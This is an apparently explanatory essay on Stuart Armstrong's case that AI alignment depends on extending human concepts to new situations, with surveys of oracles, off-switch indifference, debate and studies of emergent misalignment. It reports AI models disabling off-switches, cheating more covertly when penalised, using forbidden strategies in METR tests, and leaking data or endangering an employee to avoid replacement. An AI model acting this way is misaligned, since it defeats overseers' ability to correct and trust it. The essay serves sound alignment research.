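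Armstrong supports the claim about definitions by asking whether anyone could define "human" or "suffering" well enough to cover hive minds, or imperfect copies of a person's mind running on a computer. Yet "prevent human suffering" is a meaningful instruction, and people have some idea how to apply it to new cases. Peter Eckersley, who helped build SafeLife, cites theorems that appear to show that any formal account of what is good for a population must violate some strong moral intuition. But those theorems are about conflicts between intuitions, which could arise even if every word had an exact meaning.

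Lacking a definition of a concept isn't a problem in itself. Sotala (2015) points out in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* that very few concepts can be captured by a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. Image classifiers learn to recognise chairs from examples, even though nobody has an exact definition of a chair. Values are harder if a system searches for the places where its understanding of them is wrong, as Armstrong expects an optimiser to do.

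Armstrong applies this account to many known failures, including Goodhart's law, reward tampering (in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal) and adversarial examples (inputs that an opponent constructs so that a classifier's features no longer match the concept). In a later post, he argues that any model with fixed parameters will always have such weak points in its concepts, and that enough optimisation will therefore make it misaligned.

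Safety methods have weak points too, because people design them for scenarios they have imagined. Armstrong thinks mathematical proofs give little protection against this, since a proof only relates formal objects, and somebody still has to check that those objects match the world. For example, a proof that robot A's measured ability stays constant while it builds its subagent would be correct but would not limit the subagent.

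### Informed and uncoerced feedback

One way to avoid concept extrapolation is to let an AI carry out a plan only if a reliably informed person approves it without coercion.

A list of the expected positions of all the atoms involved would be accurate but useless to the person. The AI has to summarise the plan in human terms, including only the important details. It has to decide, for example, whether to mention the suffering of insects and, if it has concluded that insects feel pain, whether to rely on that conclusion or explain its reasoning. Armstrong adds that an accurate explanation today might leave the person less able to understand a later situation.

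"Uncoerced" is no easier to define. Pointing a gun at someone is coercion, but an AI could also use social, economic and emotional pressures, and sometimes people would want it to. They would welcome the message "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain" if it were true, unless the AI had put the child in danger or had seen the danger coming and let it grow. An AI also should not take over the world to make sure that the feedback it gets is as free and well informed as possible. The rule about feedback therefore depends on views about responsibility and power that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

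Medicine relies on a similar concept, informed consent. There is no formula for which risks doctors must mention, so they judge what a patient would want to know, and courts settle disputes. This works because people extend the concept as new cases come up. It also helps that doctors don't try thousands of descriptions of an operation to find one that gets the patient to agree, as an AI optimised for approval might.

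Giving the AI our present preferences would not solve the problem either. Armstrong argues that we do not yet have criteria for what would count as tricking someone in some future circumstances. An AI that avoids only what we now call trickery would have no reason to avoid steering us into those circumstances.

Researchers hope that scalable oversight will help people judge AI systems, either by having weaker AIs supervise a stronger one or by having two AIs debate in front of a person. Armstrong says he broke early versions several times, mostly by attacking the assumption that one debater's gain is the other's loss. If the assumption holds, each debater has a reason to manipulate the judge, and if it doesn't, the two can collude. The designers easily fixed the flaws he found, which makes him less confident in the method, though it could equally be a sign that the method improves with testing.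 He accepts that a method might succeed with only partial value generalisation if it lets people supply the judgement the AI lacks.

### Four methods that ask less of the AI

Armstrong tests his claim on methods that he once hoped would let alignment be solved in parts. One is the oracle, a confined AI that can only answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates oracles as strictly safer than general AIs but still not particularly safe, because people remain open to manipulation and may come to depend on the answers. Confinement limits what the AI can do directly, but not what people do with its answers. They can check whether 7,919 is a prime number, but if they ask how to end poverty, somebody has to decide whether the plan they will carry out is a good one.

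A second approach removes an agent's motive to interfere with its own correction. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) considers agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent may manipulate the learning process because the values it is about to learn conflict with its current ones. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that has no motive to do this.

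The same idea works for an off-switch. A robot that expects a reward of 10 for finishing its work and 0 if someone switches it off first has a reason to disable the switch. If the designers also give it 10 for being switched off, it gets 10 either way and has no reason to disable the switch or to protect it. Armstrong imagines an agent that melts down the off-button to make a commemorative coin. If the coin is worth 1 to the robot, melting the button brings its total to 11. An indifferent agent also has no reason to give its subagents an off-switch, or to avoid starting a destructive plan that nobody can reverse. Designers would prefer a corrigible agent, meaning one that respects the purpose of the switch, but such an agent has to work out what that purpose requires in new situations.

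Impact penalties aim to keep an AI safe even if its goal is dangerous, as Armstrong and Levinstein hoped, but early proposals relied on very special conditions. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* imagines an AI surrounded by chaotic antimatter that erases the effects of small changes, and assumes that the AI cannot solve the equations of chaos. It then has to define "the same future", since even a single paperclip changes the inside of the AI's box. *The mathematics of reduced impact* ignores the long-term social effects of showing that such an AI works, which it admits is a tricky point. The first success might change what everyone builds next. People could disagree about whether the designers wanted to prevent this kind of impact, but the formula has to either count it or leave it out.

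Tool AIs suggest plans and leave the decision to people, which works as long as people can judge the plans. When they can't, they need explanations they can understand, and "understandable" is another concept the AI would have to extend. Developers may also train the tool on whether its plans succeed or how highly people rate them, which gives it an incentive to obtain good ratings even for bad plans.

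Armstrong says that these methods "kind of work" but are very limited. That is a fair description, but a limited machine is enough for many purposes.

### Limited tasks

A system that checks proofs doesn't need to know whether a copied mind is human. One participant in the discussion of *Bounded AI might be viable* argues that some systems would not be powerful enough to need full corrigibility. Armstrong himself has said that an AI assistant mostly needs the ethics of its role, such as not deceiving people, obeying the law and asking when unsure. He added that nobody has to settle fundamental ethics first.

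His argument for necessity is weaker for such systems. He grants that his claims about definitions and optimisers show only that every method needs some value generalisation, perhaps not all of it. He then reasons that solving alignment includes extending values correctly, so any method that achieves alignment with partial generalisation must also solve the whole problem. If "alignment" means acting well in every possible future, his conclusion is true almost by definition. But that doesn't show that a machine needs the full skill to do one job safely for five years.

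However, "stay within your task" can be an unclear instruction. Turner's factory manager was forbidden to increase production capacity, and Shah could not tell whether the manager was still allowed to repair a broken machine. If something outside the AI enforces the limit, such as a missing network connection, the AI doesn't have to interpret it, but people still have to notice when the limit is no longer adequate. The objection therefore seems right about proof checkers and similar tools, but much less convincing for an agent that runs someone's business with access to their email and bank account.

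### One description for many failures

Even if most failures involve a concept that didn't extend, they may need different remedies. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who compares alignment to aviation safety. Engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash, so they find metal fatigue, require inspections and move on to the next fault. The post responds with a story in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him until he stops making mistakes or trying to escape. They then plan to make millions of copies of him and his friends and give them superhuman strength. Decker's comparison fails for AI systems that might behave well during tests in order to do something else later, since aeroplanes don't do this. But the story doesn't show that a single remedy would fix every fault.

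Some of the failures on Armstrong's list fit his description poorly. The basketball coach who selects by height already knows what a good player is. He needs a better measurement, because understanding the concept more deeply won't tell him which tall applicant can shoot. Other failures are about motives. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the main obstacles are not AIs' confusion or mistakes about what their supervisors want. METR's tests suggest something similar, since GPT-5.6 Sol used strategies that the tasks explicitly forbade.

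Armstrong answers that designers have to make value generalisation explicit by building the extended values into the AI's goals, because it isn't enough for the AI to know them. This broadens his term to cover bad motives as well as misunderstandings, which makes it easier to say that most failures are failures of value generalisation. But working out what a concept means in a new case and making an AI care about the answer could still be separate problems with separate solutions.

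Armstrong admits that treating all these problems as one goal and attacking it directly is a judgement call, and he calls that judgement the true crux of his plan. He proposes to test it by trying, since he expects the project either to succeed quickly or to split into disconnected problems. If he is right, progress on one failure should help with the others, and people could give much looser instructions. For example, Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings* could be told to throw the ring into Mount Doom without also being told not to rename his house "Mount Doom" and throw it in the fireplace.

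So far there is little evidence either way. In addition to ACE's results on CoinRun, Armstrong reports that it learned to tell tanks from forests when all the tank photographs came from a cloudy day and darkness predicted the label equally well. Both tests involve the same kind of failure, so success on them does little to show that one method would work for the rest of his list.

### Getting most of the way

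Armstrong's post *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities* argues that aligned AIs must generalise in a human-like way because they must reach human-like decisions in situations no human has met. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether this resemblance is necessary. Image models make mistakes that people wouldn't, yet they can be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike their training data. The essay still considers it extremely dangerous to trust AIs with strange motives and greater intelligence than ours to turn down chances to gain power.

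Other researchers expect to correct errors as they appear. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of the proof about heavy-tailed errors, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that current models already understand human values fairly well. He has written that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* suggests that a sufficiently capable AI whose goals start close enough to the right ones would correct the remaining errors itself. This depends heavily on how close the goals must start, and an AI with a slightly wrong idea of "better values" could move further from the right goals.

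Correcting errors also depends on detecting them. Christiano (2026) warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the available fixes can be relied on yet.

Developers may hope that several imperfect methods together will be enough. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the methods would fail independently or for the same reasons. If three methods each miss a tenth of dangerous situations, all three will miss only one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they miss the same situations. Armstrong's grouping therefore matters even to people who reject his remedy, because if most safety methods fail when a situation is unlike the ones their designers imagined, adding more of them will help less than it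 appears to.

### Research that also makes AI more capable

Armstrong thinks his own programme is dangerous, and when he asks whether value generalisation is safe, he eventually answers "Not at all." To extend "make people smile" to "make people happy", an AI has to learn how smiles relate to feelings, hormones and what people report, and how each can change without the others. If one candidate meaning suddenly becomes very easy to satisfy, the AI should suspect that it is a poor proxy. All this knowledge would also help the AI influence the world, and a method that works for happiness could work for any other goal, such as making money. Armstrong intends to look for a method without this side effect but isn't optimistic.

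He still wants to start early. He thinks AI companies can build very powerful systems without explicit value generalisation, but nobody can build aligned ones without it, so someone will eventually have to develop it. It is better to add a new ability to a weak system than to a strong one, and easier to build it in from the start than to add it later. This reasoning is sound if the research is necessary and developers will still be using weak systems. The second condition may not last. Christiano thinks out-of-control AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, which would leave a small research team very little time.

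Armstrong leans towards a company that keeps the results private, because they could be misused. An independent ethics board would own the patents and could block dangerous uses. He admits that the board's power would be theoretical if the staff could leave and continue the work elsewhere, and he doesn't expect to be immune to commercial pressure himself. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking a method that is supposed to keep powerful AI safe, just as they already cannot check how ACE finds its candidate rewards.

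One commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that the research would improve capabilities much. Armstrong replied that the methods most likely to improve capabilities are those that define value generalisation explicitly, which he thinks are the kind we need. He added that if AI systems start to generalise well without his help, his research would add less danger but become more urgent.

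## Whether language models already follow the intended concept

Armstrong's research would matter much less if language models already extended human concepts the way people do. Some writers on AI safety think they come close. Developers first train these models to predict enormous amounts of human writing, so the models learn words roughly as people do, from how others use them. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a programmer who wanted a machine to promote happiness would have to define happiness in code, down to mathematical operators and addresses in memory. Today anyone can type "make my grandmother happy on her birthday" and get sensible suggestions without defining happiness.

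A model can know what a word means without acting on it. After this first stage, called pre-training, a model only continues whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In 2022 OpenAI used human feedback to fine-tune a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The optimists conclude that Bostrom's problem is now tractable, though they don't call it solved. People can still trick models into ignoring their values, and models usually have to keep to those values only for the length of one conversation.

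In one example, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to. A literal system would look for farms. A language model inferred that the parents probably meant the dog had died, and it told the child to ask them. That is a good reading of the request, but the euphemism is common in books and films, so the model did not have to extend any concept to a new case.

A commenter who replied to Armstrong made a stronger claim, that pre-training copies human psychology into the model, so a model's values should extend to roughly as wide a range of situations as people's values do. Both should become uncertain in a situation that no human society has faced. But people evolved to be known as reliable partners, which is slightly different from being reliable, and some cut corners when they feel sure that nobody will find out. The commenter expects models to inherit this as well, and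 thinks that later training can make it worse. On this view, the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is not very surprising.

### Naive, guided and explicit generalisation

Armstrong thinks today's systems extend concepts either naively or with human guidance. A system generalises naively when it applies its existing categories to new cases without revising them. For example, if a classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood on snow, it will call a husky on snow a wolf until somebody retrains it.

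In guided generalisation, people watch the system and correct it, so they are the ones who judge new cases. Armstrong sees much of the work on language models as guided generalisation. Engineers add training data where a model has failed, learn from its successes and failures with customers, and build harnesses, which are programs that restrict what the model can do and steer it through a task. He contrasts this with explicit generalisation, in which the system itself can reliably extend concepts beyond its training data. Such a system would still benefit from human oversight but would not depend on it.

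His main evidence is that engineers can get a model to do well on almost any benchmark they target, while its real-world performance lags behind. He also points to self-driving cars, which in his view still need human oversight because they can't handle new situations consistently. This argument is hard to test because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained. A sceptic can therefore attribute any success to the data and count any failure as confirmation. Armstrong admits that both sides can read the evidence as strong support for their views.

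Armstrong's account of how people handle new situations is easier to test. It resembles the psychologist Gary Klein's research on how experts make sense of events. Armstrong says people notice that a situation does not fit, pick out the features that matter, and weigh them to reach a verdict. During the weighing, they keep watching for signs that their description of the situation is wrong. He thinks language models are good at the weighing because they can draw on the philosophical literature to compare what follows from different values. But people notice a misfit and select the relevant features mostly without words, so he doubts that models can learn these skills from text alone.

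### The small, pale fellow

Armstrong tried to show the gap with a disguised version of the plucked chicken. In his prompt, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. One listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another objects that the fellow fits the definition and that it would be wrong to exclude him. Armstrong asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 which listener was right.

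Claude sided with the listener who wanted to include the fellow, arguing that any definition that excludes small, pale or slow people would exclude actual humans. It recognised the story about Plato and said the first listener should have looked for a plucked bird instead of grabbing his neighbour. It did not consider that the neighbour might be a plucked bird.

One answer from one model to one prompt is very weak evidence. Armstrong concedes that the wording is misleading, since "fellow" usually means a person, although people also speak of fellow animals. Many human readers would probably make the same mistake, but he did not report asking any. Assuming the fellow is human is also the safer guess, because people who call somebody small, pale and stupid are far more often insulting a human than describing a chicken. A proper test would give people and models many disguised cases, along with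 some where the fellow is human, and count how often each group asked for more information.

Another commenter objected that the comparison with Plato's audience is unfair, because the audience could see the chicken while a language model gets only a few words. If a model's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), five tokens carry at most about 83 bits of information, far less than a glance at the bird provides. Armstrong replied that a system trained to describe scenes could solve this problem, but that descriptions will fail in other cases. They may be wrong by accident or because somebody wants to deceive the model. For example, a dishonest description of slavery can make it sound like a loving relationship by leaving out the central facts and dwelling on minor ones.

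The objection explains Claude's answer, but the difficulty remains. Many current models accept images, so anyone could show them the chicken. But an AI agent that handles a company's email learns most of what it knows from other people's descriptions, and it has to recognise when one of them doesn't make sense.

In this example, Claude plainly had the concepts of a human and a chicken but didn't suspect that anything was unusual about the case. A system could also notice that a case is unusual and work out correctly what people would want, but then do something else because that scores better. Having the right concepts, noticing unusual cases, working out what people would want and acting on it are separate abilities, and each needs its own evidence.

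### Moral judgement in familiar and unfamiliar cases

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether models pick out what matters. The researchers gave six language models 12 short moral dilemmas from published research. The models had to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and say what else they would want to know. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers picked the best human response to each dilemma. Then 590 other people compared responses in pairs, judging each of the five skills separately.

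No model did significantly worse than the human responses on any skill. The researchers then replaced the dilemmas with 12 new ones, based on unpublished stories. They removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant details. For the first skill, identifying what is morally relevant, the table converts their estimates into the share of direct comparisons each model would win against the human response. A dash means the model did not differ significantly from the human response.

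| Model | Published dilemmas | New dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Claude and Gemini also did significantly worse at weighting the features in the new dilemmas. None of the models differed significantly from the human responses in explaining why features mattered or in drawing conclusions. This fits Armstrong's account well, since the models had more trouble finding the relevant features than reasoning about them.

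The evidence is suggestive at best. The new dilemmas differed from the old ones in several ways, so the models may have struggled because the cases were new, because the wording gave fewer hints, or because the descriptions were cluttered. The judges also rated moral philosophers no higher than the other human respondents, perhaps because philosophers are no better at spotting what matters, or perhaps because lay judges reward something else, such as a natural style. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Finally, an ordinary quarrel between friends is very different from an extreme situation, even when the description is cluttered. A model can find every relevant feature of such a quarrel without having to notice that one of its concepts no longer applies.

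### The value behind a person's choices

Understanding a value that someone names is easier than inferring one from their behavior. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants clear explanations or that the patient wants family doctors. Both conclusions fit the patient's choices, just as "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fitted the same CoinRun levels.

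*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) contains thousands of such cases. In each one, a model saw a user's earlier choices between two AI assistants, where the preferred assistant always combined a value, such as avoiding harm, with a shallow feature, such as formal language. The researchers then swapped the features, so that avoiding harm came with informal language, and the model had to predict the user's choice. Across nine models and more than 100,000 trials, the models followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

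Every model scored below chance, from 23 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini to 40 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Whether a model saw about five earlier choices or 40 made almost no difference, as expected when both readings fit every example. Letting the models reason step by step lowered the figure to 25 per cent, because they often focused on the shallow features in their written reasoning. Telling them outright to go by the deeper value raised it only to 33 per cent.

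That last result is the most worrying, because the instruction left no doubt about what the researchers wanted. The models did much better in separate checks where the researchers told them which values the options expressed. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that part of the difficulty is inferring the value from a pattern of choices. In terms of Armstrong's two stages, the models could recognise the right meaning when given it but often failed to produce it themselves.

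Without that instruction, a low score is not clearly a mistake. Somebody who has picked formal language 40 times out of 40 may really like formal language, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable. Their human participants predicted choices correctly in 91 per cent of trials, but they had a different task from the models, because the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. People who had to infer it might also have gone by the formal language. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the result is more useful for designing tests of this skill than for judging the newest systems.

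### Narrow training with broad effects

A model's behaviour can change a great deal while most of its knowledge stays in place. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models. They also fine-tuned a second copy of each on secure code, to separate the effect of the security holes from that of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o then scored each model's answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, where higher meant better aligned.

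| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

None of the models became detectably less accurate on a test of general knowledge. The fine-tuning examples showed only bad code, so they did not determine how a model should talk to someone about other subjects, such as their marriage. In those conversations, the models behaved in a way that nobody had asked for. Betley's group later fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century.

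A popular explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning selects among them. Somebody who quietly writes unsafe code is more likely to be malicious than competent and kind, so training on such code favours malicious characters in general. A 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues supports this. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to deceive and sabotage elsewhere, but not when their instructions had said cheating was acceptable. The models cheated in both cases, but cheating with permission does not suggest a bad character.

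Costa and Vicente think that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had each model answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme answers 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. The figure was 48 per cent after training on secure code, so much of the increase came from fine-tuning itself.

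The two explanations differ on whether the intended concept survives. If training only selects a darker character, the model still has its old concepts but may not act on them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives some evidence for this. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. They had earlier found a pattern of internal activity in the original model that corresponded to honesty. When they added this pattern to the fine-tuned model as it wrote, its score on an honesty test rose from 46 to 79 per cent, above the original model's 56 per cent, and misaligned answers fell to about a quarter. The fine-tuned model could evidently still use its old representation of honesty, even though it had stopped acting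 on it.

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with Mistral 7B, a small model they had trained to be helpful but not to be safe. It gave unsafe responses to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. They fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe ones. A larger model had written the safe answers by revising harmful ones according to one of four short statements of principles, based on consequentialism (judging actions by their results), duties, virtues, and subordination to humans.

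Some copies were trained on safe answers about only one kind of harm, either harassment or illegal acts. They still became much safer on all kinds of harm, including those the researchers had carefully filtered out of the training examples. Even in the worst case, the rate of harmful responses fell by about 56 percentage points. The models also adopted much of the outlook behind their principles, though this was less clear for subordination. For instance, copies trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with utilitarian statements, although they had not been trained on such statements.

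This is some of the best evidence for the commenter's view that models learn values that carry over to new cases. However, helping someone build a weapon and spreading false information are familiar wrongs that people have written about at length, so the experiment does not show what the models would do in a case that people have hardly written about.

Del Pinal and colleagues also found that the safety ranking of the four sets of principles changed with the range of harms in the training examples. The model trained on virtues was the safest when the examples covered every kind of harm, but the consequentialist model was the safest when they covered only harassment. A developer who chose a model by testing on familiar cases would therefore have picked the wrong one for less familiar cases.

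### Predicting how far a change will spread

Broad effects would be less dangerous if developers could predict them. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that they often can. After a suitable transformation, the strength of a trait in the area where a model was fine-tuned is linearly related to its strength in another area, so researchers can estimate one from the other. But they first need measurements from both areas to fit the line, and they don't have these for a situation that has not arisen yet.

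In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. This activity partly predicted how well aligned the model's answers to each question would be after the fine-tuning. Developers could in principle use this method for any situation they can describe in words, but not for one that nobody has thought of.

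Even a good prediction may apply only to the model that researchers studied. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took copies of a model from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction switched repeatedly as pre-training went on. The researchers suspect that the internal representations behind the effect can break down and recover during pre-training. People's concepts don't usually shift so much that the same lesson, taught a month later, would have the opposite effect.

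### Writing down the reasons as well as the rules

Developers now use written principles as well as examples to tell a model what they want. Anthropic publishes a long document, which it calls a constitution, about the character and values that Claude should have, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) relates some of the differences between them to an old disagreement over whether to give clear rules or to develop values and judgement that can be applied in context. Schauer's park wardens face much the same choice. The hope behind the second approach is that a model that knows why a rule exists will cope with cases the rule does not cover. The two documents differ in emphasis, since Claude's constitution also contains some absolute prohibitions, and under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should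 respect the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording.

Li and colleagues tested whether written reasons change what a model learns from examples. They trained two copies of a Llama model on different sets of artificial documents about the model's intended values. One set explained certain cheese preferences by a love of affordable things, and the other explained the same preferences by a love of American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

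The conversations about cheese fit both values, and the documents determined how each model generalized from them. Unlike methods such as DivDis, this approach doesn't need somebody to label the cases that distinguish between the values, but it works only where the documents' writers know which value they mean.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem, with a specification that explained, among other things, how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained models on documents about the specification, then fine-tuned them on short conversations. In the test, each model acted as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and had the chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. When the models were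 instead fine-tuned on conversations that included written reasoning, without training on the documents, the rates were 48 and 14 per cent.

The test differed greatly in form from the training, since the agent had to use tools and discover the threat for itself, but the specification was written with the temptation in mind. The results show that models can apply an explained principle in a new setting, which is easier than working out a principle for a situation that no one had considered. With enough examples, fine-tuning that included written reasoning nearly caught up on one of the two models.

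Li and colleagues also compared three specifications based on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and a third broke them down into many detailed rules. Both additions improved behaviour. With only the five rules, one of the models reinterpreted its safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20 per cent of cases. The detailed rules reduced this to 12 per cent, and the explanations to 2 per cent. This result fits Fuller's view that rules should be read by their purpose.

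OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model on documents about misaligned AI. The model behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reinforcement learning and other training for reasoning. The effect also didn't carry over to more realistic conversations and agent tasks, where training on documents about aligned AI gave much the same scores. OpenAI calls these early results, and they don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, who used a different kind of document and followed it with matching examples. But the most capable models all go through extensive training for reasoning, so a method whose effects don't last through it would be of little use for those models.

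*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) makes both points on a smaller scale. It finds that training on the reason for a behaviour helps the behaviour carry over to new cases, and that later fine-tuning on harmless data can erase the behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. A developer who checks only those abilities would not notice the loss.

### More capable models

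Even a model whose values now resemble ours might extend them differently than we would as it becomes more capable. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* assumes for the sake of argument that pre-training gives a model a human-like character. If developers then use reinforcement learning to make the model superintelligent, it will have to work out how a superintelligent version of that character would behave. The essay argues that people who became wiser would extend their values by a different process, so they and the model could end up with different values even if they started with the same ones.

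*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* explains why abilities might survive that training better than values. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "act intelligently" is a relatively simple rule that helps with many tasks. The essay argues that this preference does much less to make a network act on human values in new situations. The experiments on emergent alignment suggest that this is too pessimistic for models that have only recently finished learning from human text, since a few hundred examples were enough to bring out broadly better behaviour. But the experiments do not cover models that were then trained for a long time to maximise a score. Even the optimists expect a model to acquire less human-like values when developers optimise it for goals that have little to do with people.
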